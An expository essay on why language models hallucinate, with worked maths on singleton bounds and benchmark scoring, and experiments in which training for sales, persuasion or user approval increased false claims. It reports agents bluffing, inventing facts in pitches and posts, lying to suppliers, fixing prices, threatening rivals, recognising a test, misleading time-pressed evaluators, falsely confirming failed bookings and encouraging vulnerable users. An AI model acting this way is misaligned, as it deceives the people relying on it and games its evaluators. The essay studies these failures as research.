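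Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term is 2/364, or 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%, so a calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthday answers wrong. With only a million statements, that minimum would be under 8%. As the corpus grows, the third term shrinks and the bound approaches the singleton rate, hence the rule of thumb that a 20% singleton rate means an error rate of at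 least 20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the bound, which in this example would be at most 20.1%.

The birthdays that appear once serve to estimate how often someone will ask about a birthday that never appeared, and they are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. The result also depends on the assumption that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails, though an assistant that mostly gets questions about celebrities would presumably make fewer. They report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

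Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound that left out questions and the option of not answering. They suggest that perhaps half of the facts in posts about who ate what and where appear only once, so a calibrated model would invent about half of the facts it generates of this kind. The singleton rate for capital cities is close to zero, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely make any.

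### What the bound leaves out

The theorem applies to models that imitate the distribution of their corpus. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines everything else. Both predict ordinary text very badly, so δ is large and the bound permits an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. A system that looks up facts before it replies can also avoid hallucinating if it declines to answer when it finds nothing.

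The argument also does not cover facts given to the model in its input. If a hotel's record lists breakfast as costing extra, a program can check a reply against the record and discard any reply that contradicts it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur. This matters for booking assistants because many of their false statements contradict or go beyond the information they have. SimpleTOD, for instance, could have replied "I can't confirm that yet" instead of announcing a successful booking.

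The singleton argument also fails to explain some well-known errors. Invented references became one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination, although by this argument they should be rare, because authors publicise their work and a paper's title usually appears in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Another of their examples is counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. The first theorem still applies to such cases, since a poor model is bad at sorting true statements from false ones, but counting singletons does not predict them.

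### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for any birthday it has not seen. Several methods, including RLHF, reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models hinders efforts to reduce it.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still score higher if the chance were only 1%. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, an answer with probability c of being right scores c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the 60% guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average,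 so the model does better to abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 60% guess | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so a model can acquire a tendency to guess even if no one rewards guessing directly. The Success rate for booking systems also gives no credit for admitting that a phone number is missing.

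Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects a simple remedy for hallucinations in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of the paper, published in *Nature*. A model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while correct ones fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade. But all four models lost accuracy, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

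The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The double-checked answers now scored higher for every model and at every penalty. At zero penalty, the gains were only one or two points and came from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. Without the double check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered, even though each question stated the penalty for an error.

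This experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a working remedy, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the theory as a whole names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate them empirically. Stating a penalty in the question is also somewhat artificial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because real users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be.

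### Can a model tell which answers are wrong?

Changing the grading helps only if the model can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can do this well enough. I think this is the most serious problem with the proposal.

 

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is calibrated. If it answered only when its confidence was at least 75%, it would decline every question, including the 60% it would have answered correctly.

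Yona and colleagues measure how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives a score of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Published scores for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with a score of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, cutting errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at scores of 0.95 or more.

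Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge instead of answering flatly or declining. A model that would give conflicting answers if asked again can offer its best guess and say that it is unsure. To do this, it needs access only to its own uncertainty, not to the truth. The user still gets the 60% of answers that are correct, though they are marked as doubtful. Hedging wouldn't help with errors the model makes confidently and consistently. Yona and colleagues concede that better methods might find a signal inside models that indicates whether an answer is true, but they are sceptical that one exists for the whole range of rare facts.

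A different objection holds that no amount of abstention training can eliminate hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and all possible questions, and define the true answer to question i as something other than what model i replies. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. This is compatible with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that a model free of hallucinations is easy to build, because the two count errors differently. In the list argument, any reply other than the defined answer is a failure, including "I don't know". The argument also gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask, since it defines the true answers specifically so that each model gets one wrong.

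*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstention and calibration help but argues that they are only part of the problem. A model that retrieves the right facts may still misread them, or fail to resolve a conflict between them and what it learned in training.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models abstained in 66% of replies and assigned the imaginary microbe to a category in 33.6%. This fabrication rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. All of these models were pretrained, so pretraining alone evidently doesn't determine how often a finished model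 guesses.

Developers report low hallucination rates for newer models, but these figures depend on the details of the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI also revised the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Models also still get some easy questions wrong. On a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly every time, the best score was 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

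Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. Net scores range from −100 to 100. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score is now 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon, although a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy.

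The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so a model that declined everything would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures are enough to work out roughly how two of the models divide their answers:

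| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by about 9 points on accuracy alone, but it gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. If the same answers were graded with a penalty of 3 for each error, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

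## Experiments that train models to sell, win votes or persuade

The iPhone example used invented acceptance rates, so it couldn't show whether false replies earn more reward than true ones. One of the earliest experiments on this question was *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory. They built agents that divide a small pool of books, hats and balls by typed conversation. Each side has its own point values for the items, which the other side can't see, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

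The researchers trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the number of points it won against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The resulting agents sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to them and later gave these up as if making a concession. Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and a ball, and the agent gets 4 points for each hat, 2 for the ball and nothing for books. It can open by asking for the books and the hats, then offer to give up the books in exchange for the ball. The other side can't check whether the books were worth anything to the agent, and if it accepts, the agent gets the full 10 points.

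Lewis and colleagues pointed out that nobody programmed this bluffing tactic, but they gave only examples of it and didn't count how often it occurred before and after RL. People who bargain for points also bluff, so the network may have learned to bluff from the crowd workers. To find out what the reward adds, an experimenter has to count the same model's false statements before and after training on that reward.

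### Three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made such counts for two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model separately to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For sales, the training worked like this:

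1. The model reads a product description and writes two pitches, each preceded by a passage of reasoning.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 shoppers, each with a short biography. (One is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.) Each shopper reads both pitches, comments on them and picks one.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the pitch that most shoppers chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other.

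This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the shoppers' comments. El and Zou trained on 1,024 items per market and tested on another 1,024.

The prompts told the models to be accurate. A sales pitch had to stay "true to the provided description", a speech had to be faithful to the biography, and a post had to be faithful to the facts while getting as many likes as possible. The untrained models received the same instructions, so any increase in falsehood after training occurred despite them.

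GPT-4o then graded the test messages. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that didn't appear in the source text. For pitches, the grader looked for "misrepresentation", a category El and Zou based on the US law against deceptive trade practices. In the table below, a win rate of 50% means that the simulated audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

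| Market | Model and method | Win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
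| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

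The abstract, which El and Zou also used for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, confusingly combines some figures from different training runs. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama's rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from Llama's text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same run.

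The percentages in the abstract also make small changes look large. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, but that is an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the grader three times and report how much its verdicts varied, but this doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the models again. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 17 posts to 49, is too large to dismiss as chance.

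Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter with text feedback, even though its posts became more popular. The audience and the reward were the same as for Qwen, so the same objective can increase disinformation in one model and reduce it in another. This fits the KL formula, where the result depends on what the starting model already tends to write. Perhaps Llama's invented figures tended to appear in posts that the audience disliked for other reasons, but the experiment doesn't test this.

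El and Zou also looked for two kinds of content that may be harmful without being false. Populist phrases such as "take back" became more common in speeches, rising from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama with text feedback. It is debatable whether this is harmful, since candidates also use such phrases sincerely. Encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in posts rose from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen and from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama with text feedback, an increase of three or four posts in a thousand. The grader is less reliable here, as it missed four of ten such posts in a check against human labels.

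### What the extra wins came from

The lies that GPT-4o flagged were too rare to explain much of the rise in the models' win rates. It flagged 2.6% of the pitches Llama wrote after training with text feedback. Even if each of these had won over all 20 shoppers instead of half of them, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 2.4 of 7.5 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggerations that GPT-4o did not flag.

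The grader probably missed some false details. For sales, it judges whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that is likely to be unfair or deceptive, which is an odd way to check for them. One of El and Zou's examples is a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch makes no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentions "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it describes the case as silicone, which isn't in the product description. Either claim could help to sell the case, but the vaguer one is hard to classify as true or false.

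The posts about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, suggest how training could make a model less accurate without rewarding inaccuracy. The source article reports at least 78 deaths. The untrained model's post gives no numbers. The version after rejection fine-tuning correctly says that at least 78 people died and 180 were injured, and the version after text feedback says that 80 died. If the audience prefers posts with specific figures, training will produce more figures, and some of them will be wrong.

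Selecting the winner of two posts can less than double the share that contain an invented figure. If a share p of posts contains one, at least one of two posts will contain one with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², and the share among winners reaches this maximum only if the audience always chooses the post with the invented figure. Qwen started at 1.66%, so a model that copied the winning posts exactly would reach at most 3.3%. Rejection fine-tuning brought Qwen to 3.97%. The excess is small enough to be chance, but Qwen might also have learned a general preference for detailed posts and then written more details than the posts it learned from.

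### Selecting replies by predicted belief change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion and accuracy in a much larger experiment. It recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, in points on this scale.

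Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of claims, these scores correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

The researchers then tried two ways of making Meta's Llama models more persuasive:

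- **Fine-tuning on successful conversations.** They fine-tuned Llama on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study.
- **Selection by a reward model.** They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction.

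The second method scores candidate replies much as CHAI does, but by predicted change in belief instead of sale price. Both methods aim at persuasion, but they affected accuracy in opposite ways. The table also includes two other comparisons from the same experiments.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with reward-model selection | +2.32 | −2.22 |
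| Llama fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 405B told to fabricate, compared with being told to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Choosing training data by task success doesn't always reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning made Llama more accurate, even though every conversation it was trained on had been chosen for persuasiveness. This is possibly because many of those conversations came from stronger models with better knowledge, and Llama learned to argue as they did. But fine-tuning didn't make Llama detectably more persuasive, so this isn't an example of gaining persuasion and accuracy together.

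Persuasiveness and accuracy can rise together, at least when the improvement comes from a more capable model and not from selecting for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same general training for conversation and found that a tenfold increase in computing power for pretraining added about 1.8 points of persuasion. The larger models were also more accurate.

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is much larger than the effect of reward-model selection. OpenAI changed the model's training between August 2024 and March 2025, and the newer version was both more persuasive and much less accurate in these conversations. A developer's ordinary updates can therefore have a larger effect than an attempt by researchers to make a model persuasive. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so this comparison doesn't show why persuasiveness rose or accuracy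 fell.

### More claims and more errors

The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade, including telling stories, appealing to moral values and emphasizing facts and evidence. Emphasizing facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion on average. The researchers' reward model also increased the number of claims Llama made, by 1.15 per conversation.

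A system that makes more claims at the same accuracy will make more false ones. In these conversations, accuracy also fell. When asked to emphasise facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. That is roughly nine or more false claims per conversation, compared with about two.

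One plausible explanation is that a model uses the best-known facts first. Only a few widely reported statistics may support a housing policy, so a model that needs 25 claims has to use obscure ones or make them up. The singleton argument is a reason to expect that pretrained models are most likely to be wrong about facts that are rare in their training data.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and use of personal information. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4 in the experiments. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average system made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Its users would therefore hear about seven times as many inaccurate claims and about three times as many accurate ones.

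### Are false claims more persuasive?

These results have two possible explanations. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because a model can tailor them to the argument, or they might be a by-product of making many claims. If the first explanation is right, adding a fact check will make the system less effective at its task. If the second is right, a check that replaces false claims with true ones should barely reduce its effectiveness, at least where enough true ones exist.

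To test whether false claims make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than when they told it to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. Its measured effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be chance. The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They take both results as evidence that the false claims are a by-product.

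I would put more weight on the second result, because the instruction to fabricate barely worked.

Permission to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half an extra false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if a false claim persuaded people twice as well as a true one, that would add only about 0.15 points to the persuasive effect, far too little for the experiment to detect. The result still counts against the idea that a persuader gains a lot from such permission.

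Under the KL formula, training can make false replies more common even if correcting each false claim would leave the reward unchanged. This happens when false replies earn more reward for another reason, such as containing more claims. The by-product explanation also fits the small number of flagged pitches in El and Zou's markets. A designer who checks only whether false claims raise the reward may therefore miss the more common problem, in which a style of reply that earns more reward also happens to contain more errors.

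### A profit goal in the prompt

More capable models can pursue a goal given only in their instructions, without further training. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

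In a July 2026 test by Andon Labs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made more money than the other models. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that it invented quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers, and refused refunds to keep the money. In the Arena, it first objected that price fixing was illegal under US antitrust law but later proposed it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't cooperate, Opus 5 tried threats and bribes. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke one. Unlike Opus 4.6, an earlier version, it did not lie to customers.

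The simulation gave the models little reason to expect consequences. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, they could report misconduct to management, but every report received the same automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon". The results contrast with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published the same month, which reports no new concerning alignment properties. A model can evidently do well in a developer's general assessment and still deceive suppliers in a business simulation.

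*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes most hallucinations, so it's closer to a test of honesty than of truthfulness. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested and failed to get. The supplier had no way to check the claim and matched the false price, so the lie directly got the model a cheaper offer.

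However, the model that earned the most was also the one that didn't lie:

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

A high score therefore doesn't require lying, though GPT-6 Astra might have earned even more by lying. The same goal in the prompt also led to different kinds of misconduct in different models. Opus 5 fixed or tried to fix prices with its rivals in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and always decided against it.

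Some of these differences probably come from training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that this version of Claude earned less than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive behaviour, although it still joined some price cartels. Novak writes that Anthropic had removed training on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, and that Andon Labs believes this training had contributed to the dishonesty. The result suggests that the training mattered, but successive versions of Claude differ in many other ways. The lower earnings may also have had little to do with honesty, because a model without that training might be easier to cheat.

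### Simulated audiences and small models

El and Zou checked whether their simulated shoppers resembled real ones. They showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. This suggests that training against a simulated audience can produce text that real people prefer.

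The test shows almost nothing about how people react to falsehoods. At the 2.6% rate measured for this model, only one or two of the 49 pitches would contain a flagged misrepresentation. Participants also chose between two descriptions without buying anything, so they, like the simulated shoppers, couldn't discover that a watch case wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated information, which might reduce the problem.

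El and Zou repeated their experiments with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by margins similar to or larger than before. Misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18% on average, and populist phrases rose by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three runs. The increases in disinformation in the first experiments may therefore depend on what a particular audience likes.

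El and Zou also mention that GPT-4o-mini may prefer messages that resemble its own writing. A model trained on its choices would then partly learn to imitate GPT-4o-mini. The human test suggests that this preference doesn't fully explain the sales gains, but El and Zou didn't run such a test for speeches or posts.

Small models suit these experiments because researchers can train them with little computing and compare them before and after training. All of El and Zou's reported experiments took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. An effect found in a model with 8 billion parameters may have the same direction in larger models but a different size. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied reward-model selection to commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average, compared with 2.32 for Llama. They suggest that commercial models give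 more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A company that retrained such a model directly wouldn't face the same limit.

Another difficulty is that the most capable models may recognise a simulation. In November 2026, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 had identified Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled details from the paper about it, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and finished twelfth. A model that suspects a test might behave more honestly than it would in a real shop, or it might lie more freely because it believes nobody will be harmed.

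In some future markets, however, people may let AI assistants shop for them, as El and Zou point out. A seller's model would then write for a buyer's model, and the simulation would be close to the real setting. An important difference could remain, since the buyer's assistant, unlike the simulated shoppers, could look up the manufacturer's specifications before choosing a watch case.

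## Experiments that train models to please the user

A reward for sales leaves out the customer's interests. A reward for user approval looks safer because the person who rates the answer also has to rely on it. It can also penalize faults that the designer never thought of. If a user gives a thumbs down for a wrong date, a rude tone or a dangerous suggestion, training makes such replies less likely.

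Users can reward accuracy only where they notice it, and they also reward things they like for other reasons. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a reply is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how highly a reward model trained on such judgments scores it. RLHF directly raises only the reward model's score. If people mistake confident wrong answers for right ones, the reward model learns the same mistake, and RL makes such answers more common.

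### Judges who want the right answer

Wen and colleagues tested this with people who had no reason to prefer flattery. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and to argue for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to pick the correct option, and earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

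| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three experiments. When the reward was based on judgments of the same task, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

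Three minutes is short for a passage of that length, so a reader who took longer would probably do better. But many chatbot users spend even less time checking a reply, and they aren't paid for getting it right.

The same problem appears on a smaller scale with citations. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected users' choices between answers from models with web search, found that people preferred answers with more citations. Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as those that supported their claims, with estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29. On a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found that users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. These users may have known the literature better or taken more care. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges also penalised answers whose citations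 didn't match their reference lists, a mismatch readers can spot without opening the sources.

### Thumbs up for a failed booking

The result that approval training can produce outright manipulation comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained for safety, and repeated a simple cycle:

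1. The model talks to simulated users in thousands of generated situations.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies.
3. Training makes the replies with especially good ratings more likely and those with especially bad ratings less likely.

In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the assistant mentions the error. After training on these ratings, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk them out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. SimpleTOD also announced bookings without evidence, but it was copying human clerks. In this setting, the model rarely behaved this way before training, so the increase comes from the feedback.

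The other three settings produced different kinds of harm:

- **Therapy.** Users who strongly wanted to take drugs or commit violence rated supportive replies highly, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave better ratings later in the conversation.
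- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. A pretrained model can already show some sycophancy, since people often agree with each other in the texts it was trained on. In these experiments, harmful forms of sycophancy appeared within a few rounds of training.

In all four settings, the researchers designed the simulated users to reward such replies. The experiment therefore shows how training on bad feedback affects a model, but not how common that feedback is. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, and they tested no real users. The booking setting is the easiest to justify, because any user who can't see an error may reward a false confirmation.

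### The vulnerable two percent

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably object if a chatbot encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in this setting into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement, and everyone else, who rewarded sound advice. The background text for vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the text didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

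The KL formula helps to explain why such a small group is enough. A model can adapt its reply x to the conversation c, so the formula applies to each conversation separately:

π*(x | c) = π₀(x | c) exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c).

The optimal response for a given c does not depend on the share of vulnerable users. If something in c indicates that a user will reward encouragement, the optimum shifts towards encouragement for that user and stays the same for the rest. A smaller group of vulnerable users gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but the effect showed little sign of weakening when they made up 2% of users.

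Average test scores can easily miss this behaviour. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, models trained on user feedback often scored no worse than before, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data improved the scores but barely reduced the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter had more trouble detecting this as harmful, because raising doubts about the weather in New York, for example, is sometimes good advice.

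### Hearts from real users

Meta has trained a model on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a reply from the company's chatbot will receive a heart. Only about one message in a thousand does. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights they kept at 0.7 and 0.3.

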